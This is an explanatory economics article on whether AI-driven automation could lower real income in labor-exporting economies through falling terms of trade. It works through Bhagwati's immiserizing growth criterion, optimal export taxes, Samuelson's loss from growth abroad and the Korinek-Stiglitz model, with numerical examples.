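# Could Advanced AI Cause Immiserizing Growth in Labor-Exporting Economies?

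## Terms of trade, real income and the ways growth can make a country poorer

Immiserizing growth is growth in a country's own productive capacity that lowers its real income. In *Immiserizing Growth*, Jagdish Bhagwati (1958) described how this can happen. A country that produces more of what it exports may have to accept a lower price for it, and if the price falls far enough, the larger output buys less than the smaller output did.

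Many poorer countries rely on exports produced by low-wage workers, and AI may do some of that work more cheaply. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) argued that AI could lower these countries' export prices enough to leave them worse off in absolute terms.

A labor-exporting economy mainly exports labor-intensive goods, such as garments, or services, such as call center work. Countries also export labor through migration, but a migrant's output counts in the host country's GDP, and the home country receives only the money the migrant sends back. The argument about AI and export prices concerns goods and services.

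### Terms of trade and real income

A country's terms of trade are the price of its exports divided by the price of its imports. If a country sells shirts at $5 each and buys wheat at $250 a ton, 50 shirts pay for a ton of wheat. If the price of shirts falls to $4 and the price of wheat does not change, a ton costs 62.5 shirts, and the terms of trade have fallen by 20%. Even if its workers sew as many shirts as before, the country can afford less wheat.

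Real income is what a country's earnings can buy. It differs from real GDP, the volume of what the country produces, because people do not consume the same mix of goods that they make. Statisticians measure real GDP at constant prices, so a shirt adds as much to it after its price falls as before. The System of National Accounts, the international rulebook for these statistics, therefore has a second measure, real gross domestic income, defined as "the purchasing power of the total incomes generated by domestic production" (quoted in Oulton 2019, *GDP is a measure of output, not welfare*). The difference between the two measures is the trading gain, which Kohli (2023) describes as the income a country gains or loses when trade prices change. Statistics Canada's *Real gross domestic product compared with real gross domestic income* likewise says that real income growth equals real GDP growth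 plus the trading gain.

When exports exactly pay for imports, the trading gain is easy to work out. Oulton derives it for a small economy with two goods. Balanced trade means that export price times export volume equals import price times import volume. If export prices fall by 12% against import prices, the volume of imports has to fall by about 12% against the volume of exports. Consumption is output minus exports plus imports, so the shortfall comes out of consumption, in proportion to the share of trade in GDP:

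$$\text{growth of real income} = \text{growth of output at constant prices} + \text{export share of GDP} \times \text{change in the terms of trade}$$

Suppose exports are 30% of GDP, output rises by 3% and the terms of trade fall by 12%. The fall in the terms of trade reduces real income by 0.30 × 12 = 3.6%, while the extra output adds 3%. Real income therefore falls by 0.6%, even though real GDP grows by 3%.

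The rule is a first-order approximation, accurate for small changes. If all the extra output in the example is exported, the loss is nearer 1%, because the additional goods also sell at the lower price. Dividing output growth by the export share gives the approximate price fall at which a country breaks even, which in the example is 3 / 0.30 = 10%. With the same growth, a country that exports 60% of its GDP breaks even at 5%, and one that exports 10% breaks even at 30%. Sustained growth is much harder to cancel. If output grows by 3% a year and exports stay at 30% of GDP, the terms of trade have to fall by about 10% every year, or nearly two thirds over a decade, to leave real income unchanged.

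Actual effects are usually much smaller than this. Reinsdorf (2009), in *Terms of Trade Effects*, found that trading gains and losses typically moved annual growth in US real income by 0.2 percentage points. Reinsdorf also cites an earlier table by Kohli, covering many countries over 16 years, in which the effect was 0.4% a year or more for a quarter of the countries. In the first half of 2008, however, higher prices for oil and other imported commodities cut the annual growth rate of US real income by 2 percentage points. Real income growth turned negative while real GDP kept growing.

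Two complications matter for poorer countries and for AI. First, trade seldom balances, so Reinsdorf adds a term equal to the trade balance as a share of GDP times the change in the price of traded goods relative to the price of domestic spending. With a deficit of 5% of GDP and a 2% fall in that relative price, the correction is a gain of only 0.1%, but it grows with the deficit, and a country that relies partly on migrants' remittances can run a large deficit. Second, a country may import inputs for its firms as well as finished goods. Oulton works through the case of imported energy and gets the same rule. Similarly, when the price of AI services falls, the terms of trade improve for a country that buys them from abroad.

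How far export prices fall depends first on the elasticity of foreign demand, which is the percentage rise in the quantity of exports that foreigners buy when the price falls by one percent. If the elasticity is 2, a 10% price cut raises sales by about 20% and export earnings rise, but if it is 0.5, sales rise by about 5% and earnings fall. The fall in export prices also depends on the domestic market for importables, which are goods of the kind a country imports, whether it buys them abroad or makes them itself. A country whose farms can grow more wheat when wheat becomes expensive has some protection against bad terms of trade. Bhagwati's criterion for immiserizing growth combines that protection with the response of foreign buyers and sellers.

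### Three claims

Writers use "immiserizing growth" for quite different claims. Pryor (2007), in *Immiserizing Growth As Seen By Bhagwati, Samuelson, And Others*, applies it both to Bhagwati's case and to one Paul Samuelson explored, in which growth in a trading partner worsens a country's terms of trade. It is better to keep the phrase for Bhagwati's case and to call Samuelson's a loss from growth abroad.

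Bhagwati claimed that a country's own growth can make it poorer. He assumed that only one country grows and that the rest of the world's willingness to trade stays the same, so any change in prices comes from the growing country. That country has to be large enough in its market to move the price. A small shirt exporter cannot move the price alone, but many small exporters expanding together can.

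*Burning the Bridge* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models a small economy whose firms replace local work with AI agents from foreign suppliers. Output per paid hour rises, but domestic income can fall because part of what customers used to pay local workers now goes to a supplier abroad. The argument is close to Bhagwati's in that the growth happens at home, but here income can fall even if export prices don't change.

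A different claim is that growth abroad makes a country poorer. Rival exporters may expand, or buyers may learn to make what they used to import, as in Samuelson's case. If output at home is not growing, any drop in the terms of trade lowers real income. In the worked example, by contrast, the country's own growth offset the first 10 points of the price fall.

The remedies differ too. In *Optimal Policies and Immiserizing Growth* (1969), Bhagwati noted that a country can rule out his original paradox by charging an optimum tariff, the tax on trade that makes the best use of its influence over world prices. Extra capacity widens a country's choices as long as foreigners are willing to make the same trades, so with the right tax, growth need not leave it worse off. If foreign demand falls, those choices shrink, and the country can lose even with the best available policies. For example, a tariff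 might reduce the losses of a clothing-exporting country whose customers switch to automated factories in rich countries, but it cannot restore their demand.

The most ambitious claim is that the world as a whole grows richer while labor exporters lose. Korinek and Stiglitz make this claim about labor-saving innovation, which lowers the demand for labor at existing wages. In their model, world output rises, the price of labor-intensive exports falls, and a country with only labor to sell ends up with less income than before. The result depends on how much capital the world has relative to labor. With enough capital, the gain in productivity outweighs the displacement of workers, and wages rise everywhere.

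When growth abroad makes a country poorer but raises total world income, the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Within one country, a government can tax the winners and pay the losers. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no institution exists to do this between countries, and they doubt that governments would find the political will even if one did.

### Who loses, and compared with what

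A country can fall behind without becoming poorer. If real income grows by 1% a year in a garment exporter and by 3% in the countries that buy the garments, the gap widens but both are better off. Korinek and Stiglitz think AI may halt or reverse the convergence of poor countries towards rich ones, and may also lower some countries' incomes outright. The second outcome requires much stronger evidence to establish, and it is the only one of the two that resembles the immiserizing growth Bhagwati described.

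Even an absolute loss has to be measured against a baseline. National accounts compare a country's income this year with its income last year, while economic models compare its income with an innovation to its income without it. Suppose a country's real income would have grown by 4% without AI and grows by 1% with it. AI has made its income about 3% lower than it would have been, but the country is still richer than it was a year ago. It is therefore a mistake to read a modelled loss as a forecast of falling incomes, or to take rising incomes as proof that AI did no harm.

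Workers can also lose more than their country does. In the textbook economy that Oulton uses, a rise in the price of a land-intensive export raises the real rent of land and lowers the real wage. By the same theorem, a fall in the price of a labor-intensive export such as shirts lowers the real wage while landowners gain, so the national loss understates the workers' loss. Oulton avoids the problem by assuming that everyone owns equal shares of land and labor, which simplifies national accounting but isn't true of any actual garment exporter. In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, a country with enough capital per worker gains from labor-saving innovation even though its wages fall, and its government could in principle share the gain with workers.

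National income, consumption and paid hours can also move in different directions. Levy Yeyati tracks them separately because cheaper AI agents lower the price of local services, so residents may be able to buy more while earning less. Paid hours can fall at the same time. Levy Yeyati assumes a wage floor, the lowest wage at which people will take paid work. Once wages reach it, lower demand for labor reduces hours rather than wages.

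### What each kind of evidence can test

Theory can show that each of the three outcomes is possible and under what conditions, but not how often those conditions hold. Long price series, such as the two-century record of commodity prices, measure only the price term in the real-income rule. They do not show whether a price fell because the exporter itself expanded or because others did, and without output figures they do not show whether the country became poorer.

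Studies of past growth can test Bhagwati's claim most directly because they examine the growing country itself. Sawada (2003), in *Immiserizing Growth*, measured welfare by what people chose to consume and identified 34 episodes since the Second World War in which a growing country's welfare fell, mostly in Africa and Latin America. Pryor also used data and concluded that immiserizing growth is relatively rare. Both results can be right, since 34 episodes is not many for all the world's economies over half a century. Sawada attributes the episodes to large distortions in those economies, a wider category than falling export prices.

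The best evidence on losses from growth abroad comes from automation that has already happened. Researchers can study industrial robots in rich countries and service exports since the arrival of generative AI. In both cases, they can compare exporters, or regions within an exporting country, that faced more automation with those that faced less. These comparisons are good at finding lost orders and jobs but weaker at measuring changes in national income, because workers who lose a job in one region may find one in another, and the whole country may meanwhile be buying cheaper imports. Service exports are also harder to study because the exporting firms use the same AI tools as their foreign competitors, so growth at home and growth abroad happen together.

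AI's effect on total world income has to be simulated, because nobody can observe the world economy without AI. In *Through the looking glass*, a World Trade Organization working paper, Bekkers and Kalachyhin (2025) estimate that AI would raise world GDP by 13% and trade volumes by 35% over 15 years in their most optimistic scenario. They expect lower-income economies to capture more of the gain if those countries improve their digital infrastructure and use AI widely. These estimates are evidence that the world could grow richer, but whether labor exporters lose in a simulation depends heavily on the elasticities and the pattern of AI adoption that the modellers assume. No existing data can determine those values for scenarios in which machines do nearly all work, so simulations of such scenarios can only show which assumptions would produce a loss.

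## Bhagwati's conditions for growth that makes the growing country poorer

Dividing a country's output growth by its export share gives the fall in export prices, relative to import prices, that would cancel the gain from growth. Whether prices fall that far depends on foreign buyers, home consumers and what the new capacity produces. Bhagwati avoided solving for the new world price by assuming that the price had already fallen by this break-even amount, then checking whether the country could buy all the imports it wanted. If it could not, imports would have to become even more expensive, and the country would end up poorer than before it grew.

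His model has two countries, two goods and free trade. Everyone has work, an assumption that models with a wage floor drop.

### Growth, the price fall and the market for imports

A hypothetical country makes 375 crates of shirts and 25 tons of wheat a year, and a crate of shirts trades for a ton of wheat. It exports 100 crates and imports 100 tons, so it consumes 275 crates and 125 tons. Its income is worth 400 crates, and exports are a quarter of that.

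Suppose growth adds capacity worth one crate of shirts a year, or 0.25% of income, and the expanding shirt factories hire a few workers away from the farms. At unchanged prices, shirt output rises by 1.1 crates and wheat output falls by 0.1 tons. As long as a crate of shirts still buys a ton of wheat, the country is one crate richer.

A 1% rise in the price of wheat would cancel that gain. The country imports 100 tons, so a price rise from 1 crate per ton to 1.01 adds one crate to the import bill. The real-income rule gives the same answer, since 0.25% growth divided by an export share of a quarter is 1%. Bhagwati assumed infinitesimal changes, so he could ignore the effect of slightly smaller purchases on the import bill.

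At the higher price, people are exactly as well off as they were before the growth, and they eat less wheat only because it has become more expensive relative to shirts. Suppose the 1% price rise cuts wheat consumption by 0.2%, or 0.25 tons, and raises farm output by 0.2%, or 0.05 tons. The farms also lost 0.1 tons of output to the shirt factories, so their output falls by 0.05 tons overall. The country therefore wants to import 0.2 tons less than before, or 99.8 tons.

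Foreigners now get each crate for 1% less wheat. If the elasticity of foreign demand is 0.5, they buy 0.5% more crates and hand over about 0.5% less wheat, or 99.5 tons. That leaves the country 0.3 tons short of what it wants, so the price of wheat has to rise further and growth has made the country poorer. If the elasticity is 0.9, foreigners hand over 99.9 tons, which is more than the country wants. The price of wheat then settles lower, and the country keeps part of its gain.

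In general, growth makes the country poorer if

$$\frac{C}{M}\,e + \frac{Y}{M}\,s + g \;<\; 1 - r$$

Here *C* is the country's consumption of importables, *Y* is its own output of them and *M* is its imports of them. The elasticity *e* is the percentage fall in consumption of importables when their price rises by 1% and people receive enough extra income to be as well off as before. The elasticity *s* is the percentage rise in home output of importables for the same price change. The share *g* is the part of the added capacity that goes into importables at unchanged prices, and it is negative if their output falls. The elasticity *r* is that of foreign demand for the country's exports.

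The left side of the inequality is the percentage fall in the imports the country wants to buy when their price rises by 1%, and the right side is the percentage fall in the imports foreigners are willing to supply. In the example, *C*/*M* is 1.25, *Y*/*M* is 0.25 and *g* is −0.1, so the left side is 0.25 + 0.05 − 0.1 = 0.2, and growth hurts if *r* is below 0.8. If 0.3 of the new capacity had gone into wheat instead, the left side would be 0.6 and growth would hurt only if *r* were below 0.4.

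### The two crucial conditions

Both *e* and *s* are ordinarily positive, so the left side can be smaller than the right only if *r* is below one (foreign demand is inelastic) or *g* is negative (growth reduces the home output of importables). Bhagwati called these the crucial conditions for a loss.

Neither condition alone is enough to cause a loss. If *r* is 0.6 but *g* is 0.3, foreign demand is inelastic, but the country still gains because its own farms supply enough extra wheat to hold the price down. If *g* is −0.1 but *r* is 1, the country also gains. A loss is more likely when the country produces few importables relative to its imports and when neither consumers nor producers respond much to price. This describes a country that imports nearly all its fuel and machinery and cannot do without either.

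The next table holds *C*/*M* at 1.25 and *Y*/*M* at 0.25 and gives the value *r* must be below for growth to hurt the country.

| Share of new capacity going into importables (*g*) | Weak response to prices (*e* = 0.2, *s* = 0.2) | Stronger response (*e* = 0.5, *s* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.7 | 1.13 |
| −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | no positive value |

The responses at home matter about as much as foreign demand does. With the stronger responses and *g* at −0.1, foreign demand has to be extremely inelastic before the country loses anything. With *g* at 0.3, a loss is possible only if the export is a Giffen good, which foreigners buy less of when it gets cheaper. Bhagwati mentioned Giffen goods as an extreme case that his argument does not need. *Immiserizing growth and inferior goods* covers growth that raises home output of importables so much that the country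 wants fewer imports at the old price. Fried (1983) concluded that a loss then requires inelastic foreign demand and an export that people both at home and abroad buy less of as they get richer.

When a country makes no importables, *Y* and *g* are zero and *C* equals *M*, so growth makes the country poorer when *e* + *r* is below one. This can happen only if foreign demand is inelastic, as Johnson (1959) also found in *Economic Development and International Trade*. Johnson had worked out a criterion for immiserizing growth independently of Bhagwati, and thought the phenomenon "probably a curiosum" but worth analysing.

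A negative *g* is plausible, particularly for a labor-exporting economy. Johnson explains it with a theorem by the economist Tadeusz Rybczynski. Suppose a crate of shirts, including the cotton in it, takes two workers and one hectare of land, while a ton of wheat takes one worker and two hectares. If three workers join the labor force and the amount of land stays the same, the country has to take land from wheat to employ them. Growing one ton less wheat frees one worker and two hectares. Together with the three new workers, that is enough to make two more crates of shirts. Shirt output rises by two crates and wheat output falls by one ton, so total output is worth one crate more than before and *g* is −1. With weak responses to prices, the country in the table would then lose at any *r* below 1.7, even if foreign demand were somewhat elastic.

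Technical progress can have the same effect. Bhagwati cites Johnson's proposition that if one industry becomes more productive, without any bias towards saving labor or capital, the other industry's output must fall at constant prices. The improving industry can pay workers more, so it draws them in. A technology that raises productivity mainly in a country's export sector therefore tends to push *g* below zero. This is partly offset where workers move easily between industries, because home output of importables also tends to respond more strongly to price there, and a higher *s* makes a loss less likely.

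### Why the seller's size matters

The elasticity *r* describes the demand facing the growing country, which may be very different from the world's demand for the product. Burger, an economist who studied cocoa exports from Côte d'Ivoire, derives the link between them in *Optimal export taxes* (2008):

$$\text{elasticity facing one seller} = \frac{\text{world elasticity} + (1 - \text{share}) \times \text{rivals' supply elasticity}}{\text{share}}$$

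Suppose the world buys 100 crates of shirts, of which one country sells 7, and the elasticities of world demand and rivals' supply are both 1. If the price falls by 1%, buyers want one more crate, and rivals cut their output of 93 crates by 1%, or 0.93 crates. The country can therefore sell 1.93 more crates, about 28% more than before. It faces a demand elasticity of about 28, so its growth barely moves the price. A country or group with half the market faces an elasticity of 3. All sellers together have no rivals to displace, so they face the world elasticity of 1.

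Rivals take time to respond, so even a single seller may face inelastic demand in the short run if it is large enough. Burger estimates the short-run elasticity of world demand for cocoa at 0.17 and that of world supply at about the same. Côte d'Ivoire has about 40% of the market, so the formula gives an elasticity of demand for its exports of about 0.7. Over a longer period, other countries plant more cocoa trees when the price is high, and the elasticity rises.

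Economists have disagreed about whether small clothing exporters really face such elastic demand. Razzaque, at the University of Dhaka, notes that most studies of Bangladesh put the elasticity of demand for its exports well below one. If that were right, Bangladesh would do better to tax its exports than to promote them. Razzaque finds such market power hard to explain when buyers can easily find close substitutes. *Demand elasticities in international trade* (Panagariya and colleagues, 2001) estimates the elasticity facing Bangladesh's textiles and clothing at 26, about what the formula gives for a small seller. Other studies had usually found values between 1 and 2. An earlier World Bank version by Shah, Mishra and Panagariya (1996) explains that, unlike those studies, it used US import data on narrowly defined products, for which the average value per item is a better measure of price,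 and accounted for the prices charged by Bangladesh's competitors.

Demand is much less elastic for a group of exporters than for one of them alone. In its estimates for fruit and vegetables, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) put the elasticity of demand for mangoes at 7.5 for Thailand, 14 for the Philippines and 67 for Vietnam, but at only 1.2 for Asia as a whole. If Thailand sells 1% more mangoes, its revenue rises by 0.87%, but if all of Asia sells 1% more, Asian revenue rises by only 0.17%. Mangoes are a fairly favorable case, with an estimated world elasticity of 0.84. The FAO's coffee model has elasticities between 0.10 and 0.37, so coffee exporters that expand together earn less in total.

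Assuming that what works for one exporter works when all exporters do it at once is a fallacy of composition. It also blurs the difference between immiserizing growth and a loss from growth abroad. Suppose 14 countries of equal size supply the whole market and the elasticity of world demand is 0.5. If each expands its exports by 1%, the price falls by 2% and each earns about 1% less. If one holds its exports constant while the other 13 expand, the price falls by 1.86%, and so do that country's earnings. Each country therefore does better by expanding. Its own growth causes only 0.14 points of the 2% price fall, and growth in the other countries causes the remaining 1.86 points. The 14 countries as a group suffer immiserizing growth, but almost all of each member's loss comes from growth abroad.

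For countries that sell clothing or call center work, applying Bhagwati's criterion with the world elasticity falsely predicts a loss when only a single small exporter is growing. If many similar countries are adopting the same technology, using the single seller's elasticity misses a real loss.

### What an export tax can do

A country with market power loses from growth because its exporters compete with each other. When one shirt maker sells another crate, the price falls slightly on every crate the country exports, but the shirt maker bears only a tiny part of that loss. The extra crate is worth the price times (1 − 1/elasticity) to the country. An export tax of 1/elasticity makes the shirt maker's earnings on the extra crate match its value to the country. In a two-good model, an import tariff at the equivalent rate has the same effect.

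With both elasticities on the right of the formula at 1, the best tax depends on market share as follows.

| Share of the market | Elasticity facing the seller | Best export tax |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 27.6 | 3.6% |
| 25% | 7 | 14% |
| 50% | 3 | 33% |
| 100% | 1 | no rate below 100% |

In the last row, the sellers together earn the same amount whatever quantity they sell, so they would do best to sell very little. Burger, following the trade economist Max Corden, reads a rate above 100% as a sign that further growth in output would harm the country. The study treats inelastic demand as necessary for immiserizing growth. This is narrower than Bhagwati's result because the study looks at the market for one export and leaves out the possibility that growth shrinks the industries that compete with imports.

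The right tax prevents immiserizing growth as long as foreigners are willing to make the same trades as before. In the shirt example, the country could leave the new capacity idle and consume what it did before it grew. Without a tax, no individual shirt maker has a reason to leave capacity idle.

However, the tax has to change as the country grows. Bhagwati (1969), in *The Generalized Theory of Distortions and Welfare*, cites a case from his earlier work in which a country sets the best tariff, grows, and then loses because it did not change the tariff. If the elasticities in the table applied, a country whose market share rose from 25% to 50% would need to raise its export tax from 14% to 33%.

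A government also can't take the right rate directly from the formula, because the tax changes the market share that goes into it. Burger criticises earlier studies for recommending cocoa taxes of 30% and 34% for Côte d'Ivoire this way. In Burger's own simulations, which run for about 15 years and let other countries plant more trees, the total gain to Côte d'Ivoire is 2,400 billion CFA francs with no tax, 2,485 billion at the 2002 rate of 28%, and 2,136 billion at 70%. The best rate is about 33%. If world demand is less elastic, the formula seems to give a higher tax, but the best rate in the simulation falls to 21%, because the tax then raises the world price by more and growers elsewhere plant faster in response.

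With no tax, farmers receive all 2,400 billion francs. At a 28% tax they receive 1,580 billion, and at 70% only 347 billion. The rest goes to the state and the agencies that collect the levies. A tax that prevents a national loss can therefore leave the people who produce the exports much poorer, unless the government returns the money to them.

A tax of this kind also does little for small exporters that act separately. Each of the 14 countries in the earlier example would set a tax of only a few percent, because it would consider only its own effect on the price.

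### Small countries and other distortions

A country too small to influence world prices can still lose from its own growth. Johnson (1967), in *Two Notes on Tariffs, Distortions and Growth*, showed that this can happen when the growth takes place in an industry the country protects with a tariff.

Suppose a small country exports shirts and protects its carmakers. Labor accounts for 60% of the cost of shirts and 40% of the cost of cars, and capital accounts for the rest. The country gains new capital that earns $1 a year. If prices don't change, the new capital goes into carmaking. Carmakers also need workers, so they draw workers and some capital from the shirt factories. Car output rises by $3 and shirt output falls by $2, so the country is $1 richer, measured at home prices.

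But the tariff raises the home price of cars above the world price. If the tariff is 60%, the extra $3 worth of cars would cost $1.875 abroad, while the lost shirts would have earned $2 on the world market. The country is therefore 12.5 cents poorer for every dollar that the new capital earns. With a 25% tariff, the cars would cost $2.40 abroad and the country would gain 40 cents. It breaks even at 50%. Tokarick (2016), in *Should Countries Worry About Immiserizing Growth?*, gives the general rule for two goods when labor and capital can both move between industries. For growth in capital to make the country poorer, the tariff has to exceed the labor share in the export industry divided by the labor share in the protected industry, minus one. In this example, that is 60/40 − 1, or 50%.

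The loss occurs only over a certain range of growth. Once the protected industry has replaced all imports, the tariff no longer distorts anything, and further growth makes the country richer.

In Johnson's case, unlike Bhagwati's, the danger for labor exporters comes from growth in protected industries. Tokarick shows that if capital is fixed in each industry and only workers can move, neither extra capital in an untaxed, unsubsidized export industry nor a larger labor force can make a small country poorer. Tokarick also simulated 1% increases in labor and in each industry's capital in models of 20 developing countries, using data for 2001. Only Tunisia lost, and only from more capital in farming, fishing and raw materials that compete with imports, where the average tariff was 41.2%, compared with 11.8% on manufactured goods. These models hold world prices fixed, so they do not test whether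 export growth can lower a country's terms of trade enough to make it poorer.

Bhagwati built a general theory on the structure these two cases share. In an economy that makes the most of its opportunities, three rates of exchange between any two goods are equal: the rate at which home producers can turn one good into the other, the rate at which foreigners will trade one more unit, and the rate at which consumers are willing to swap them. A distortion is anything that makes these rates unequal or keeps the economy from producing as much as it could. Under free trade, a large shirt exporter has a distortion because nobody takes account of how extra sales affect the price. In the small country with protected carmakers, the tariff itself is the distortion.

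Bhagwati showed that growth can be immiserizing under any kind of distortion. A country would receive the full gain from growth if its policies were right both before and after. But growth can also increase the loss that a distortion causes, and if the added loss is larger than the gain, the country ends up poorer. Bhagwati's 1968 paper gives the example of a wage differential. If factories have to pay more than farms for the same kind of worker, they hire too few people. Growth that draws still more workers out of the factories can then cause a loss larger than its gain.

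Bhagwati's rule is to apply a tax or subsidy directly to the source of the distortion. The remedy for market power in trade is a tariff or an export tax, and the remedy for a wage differential is a tax or subsidy on employment. If a bad policy causes the distortion, the government should remove the policy. Correcting one distortion may not help when another remains, and Bhagwati uses this to explain why opening up to trade sometimes hurts a country. Trade widens a country's choices much as growth does, so a country that moves from no trade to free trade would gain if its other policies were right, but the move can make it poorer if there is a wage differential.

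The same reasoning applies to growth that comes from research. In *Immiserizing Growth in Expanding Economies*, Dinopoulos (2005) models firms that compete to invent better products, with the winner getting a temporary monopoly. The monopoly profit can exceed the benefit to consumers, so firms may put too many workers into research and too few into making goods. If growth is already faster than is best for consumers, higher research productivity can speed it up and lower welfare. A tax on research that brings growth back to the best rate prevents this.

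## Models in which automation abroad lowers the exporter's income

A country's income can also fall because of growth abroad, when foreigners learn to make the goods it exports or to do without them. Economists worried about American progress worked out this case a few years before Bhagwati published his.

### Progress abroad in a country's export goods

After the Second World War, many countries were short of the dollars they needed to buy American goods. In his 1953 inaugural lecture, the economist John Hicks blamed this shortage on the direction of American technical progress. As Johnson summarizes the argument, that progress strongly favored substitutes for imports, so it imposed a real loss on the rest of the world, whatever happened to money and exchange rates. For example, if American chemists find a cheaper way to make artificial rubber, Americans buy less natural rubber, its price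 falls, and the countries that grow it can afford fewer American machines.

Hicks also conjectured that a country whose capacity grows evenly in all industries benefits its trading partner. Kemp (2009), in *An inaugural conjecture*, reports that this is true if people in the growing country keep buying goods in the same proportions as they get richer. That country then has more exports to sell and wants more imports, so its partner gets a better price. Growth abroad is therefore a danger to a country mainly when it is concentrated in the goods that country sells.

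MacDougall (1975), in *Notes on Professor Hicks's model of the dollar problem*, suggested that changes in the terms of trade may not matter much in the long run for the US or for the rest of the world as a whole. But a country that sells mainly shirts is much more exposed to progress in shirtmaking than the rest of the world as a whole, which sells almost everything.

*Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists* (Samuelson, 2004) illustrates the argument with a numerical example in which China makes progress and the US may lose. The US has 100 workers, who can each make 2 units of good 1 or 0.5 units of good 2. China has 1,000 workers, who can each make 0.05 units of good 1 or 0.2 units of good 2. Everyone spends half their income on each good, so the square root of the product of the quantities consumed measures real income.

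Without trade, the US makes 100 units of good 1 and 25 of good 2, which gives a real income of 50, or 0.5 per worker. With free trade, the US makes only good 1 and China makes only good 2. Each country produces 200 units and trades half of them for half of the other's. Real income per worker doubles in both countries, to 1.0 in the US and 0.1 in China.

If Chinese workers become four times as productive in good 2, which China exports, American income doubles because imports are cheaper, and China's income doubles too. With less elastic demand, China can lose from its own progress, which Bhagwati called immiserizing growth. In Samuelson's example, China's share of world income falls from a half to a fifth, and its consumption goes from 100 units of each good to 40 of good 1 and 160 of good 2.

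The US loses if China instead gets better at making good 1, which the US exports. Suppose each Chinese worker can now make 0.8 units of it. Both countries must then give up 4 units of good 1 to make one unit of good 2, so neither gains from trade. American real income falls by half, back to 0.5 per worker, while Chinese real income rises from 0.1 to 0.2. Total real income in the two countries rises by a quarter, from 200 to 250. The US loss occurs even though everyone still has a job, and it lasts as long as the new technology does.

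The loss can occur even when trade continues. Samuelson adds a third good, which both countries make at first, and assumes people spend a third of their income on each good. China's productivity in the third good then doubles, which is just enough to end American production of it. American workers all move into good 1, and the United States imports all of its good 3 at the same price in terms of good 1 as before. But Chinese workers have moved from good 2 to good 3, so good 2 becomes scarcer and its price doubles. Americans consume as much of goods 1 and 3 as before but half as much of good 2, and their real income falls by 20.6%.

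A poorer country could also lose, although the loser in these examples is a rich one. Samuelson gives the example of a New York bank that moved its call center work from South Dakota to Bombay. If software in New York takes over those calls, India loses the export.

### How far the replies to Samuelson help labor exporters

In *The Muddles over Outsourcing*, Bhagwati, Panagariya and Srinivasan (2004) did not dispute the arithmetic, but they thought it far from certain that Chinese and Indian growth would harm the US. They pointed out that Johnson had shown in the 1950s that growth abroad can help or harm a country. As people in the growing countries get richer, they buy more imports, and this can outweigh the effect of their making more of those goods at home. Countries that become more alike also trade more within industries, as when India runs call centers and the US sells more valuable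 services.

Both replies are weaker for a labor exporter facing automation. Rich countries with automated clothing factories have more money to spend on imports, but this helps a garment exporter only if it can sell them something that machines cannot make as cheaply. Trade within industries helps the country that does the simple work only as long as that work still needs people.

Bhagwati and colleagues also stress that free trade never leaves a country as a whole worse off than not trading at all. In Samuelson's example, progress abroad can push American income no lower than 0.5, because Americans can always produce for themselves. A country can therefore lose no more from progress abroad than it gains from trade. This limit is reassuring for a large and diverse economy, but much less so for one that cannot make its own fuel, machinery or medicine.

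The result also changes when a model has many countries instead of two. In *The Global Welfare Impact of China*, di Giovanni, Levchenko and Zhang (2014) tested Samuelson's conjecture in a model of 75 economies with 19 manufacturing industries. In one simulation, Chinese productivity grew by 14% in every industry. In another, average productivity grew by the same amount, but the industries in which China lagged furthest behind caught up. The other 74 countries gained 0.42% on average from this catch-up growth, against 0.01% from even growth. The US was among the countries that did better, although by Samuelson's reasoning catch-up growth should be worse for rich countries.

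Buyers compare each supplier with all their other suppliers. Many countries are good at making clothing, so another productive clothing maker adds little for buyers and takes sales from the rest, whereas a new computer maker benefits nearly everyone because few countries are good at making computers. By the same logic, if rich countries automate sewing, they become good at something many poor countries already do well, and labor exporters lose sales.

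di Giovanni and colleagues also compared the world economy with one in which China does not trade at all. Trade with China raises real income by 0.13% on average, but nine countries lose, with Honduras (−0.27%) and El Salvador (−0.21%) losing most. In an earlier draft, di Giovanni, Levchenko and Zhang (2011) noted that many producers of textiles and clothing were among the losers. These losses are real but small, even though they come from the entry of the world's largest labor-intensive exporter.

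Samuelson's two-good example also shows why even the best tariff cannot rule out a loss of this kind, the point Bhagwati made in *Optimal Policies and Immiserizing Growth*. Before the invention, China had to give up 4 units of good 2 to make a unit of good 1, so the US could have used a tariff to get China's 100 units of good 2 for as little as 25 units of good 1. That would have raised American income from 1.0 to 1.32 per worker. After the invention, China gives up no more good 2 to make a unit of good 1 than the US does, so no tariff can raise American income above 0.5. The US would therefore have lost more income from the invention if it had already been using such a tariff.

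### An innovation that needs less labor

Korinek and Stiglitz replace the foreign competitor with machines. In their model, a poor country has workers and no capital. Its workers make simple intermediate goods, one unit per worker, and the country exports all of them in exchange for consumption goods. Rich countries combine these intermediate goods with capital to make the consumption goods:

$$Y = K^{a} L^{1-a}$$

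Here *Y* is world output, *K* is the world's capital and *L* is the world's raw labor, including that of rich countries. Capital means every input except raw labor, so it includes workers' skills. With competitive markets, owners of capital receive a share *a* of output and workers receive 1 − *a*. One way to read the formula is that production consists of many tasks, with machines doing a share *a* and workers doing the rest.

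Each worker earns (1 − *a*)*Y*/*L*. Since each worker makes one unit of exports and prices are measured in units of imports, the wage is also the exporter's terms of trade. The country's whole income is the wage times the number of its workers.

An innovation raises *a*, which means that machines take over some of the tasks that workers used to do. The effect on output for a small increase in *a* is

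$$\frac{dY}{da} = Y \ln\frac{K}{L}$$

This is positive only if *K*/*L* is above 1. Below that, capital is too scarce for automation to pay, and producers keep the old technique. The effect on the wage *w* is

$$\frac{dw}{da} = \frac{Y}{L}\left[(1-a)\ln\frac{K}{L} - 1\right]$$

The first term in the brackets is the productivity effect: world output rises, and workers receive a share of it. The −1 is the displacement effect: that share gets smaller because workers do fewer of the tasks. Displacement is stronger, and labor loses, if

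$$1 < \frac{K}{L} < e^{1/(1-a)}$$

where *e* is the constant 2.718. If *a* is 0.4, the upper limit is about 5.3. If *a* is 0.6, it is about 12, so the range in which automation lowers wages gets wider as machines do more of the work.

Suppose *K*/*L* is 2 and an innovation raises *a* from 0.40 to 0.45. World output per worker rises 3.5%, from 1.320 to 1.366. Workers' share of it falls from 60% to 55%, so the wage falls 5.1%, from 0.792 to 0.751. The exporter produces as much as before, so its real GDP does not change, but its real income falls 5.1%.

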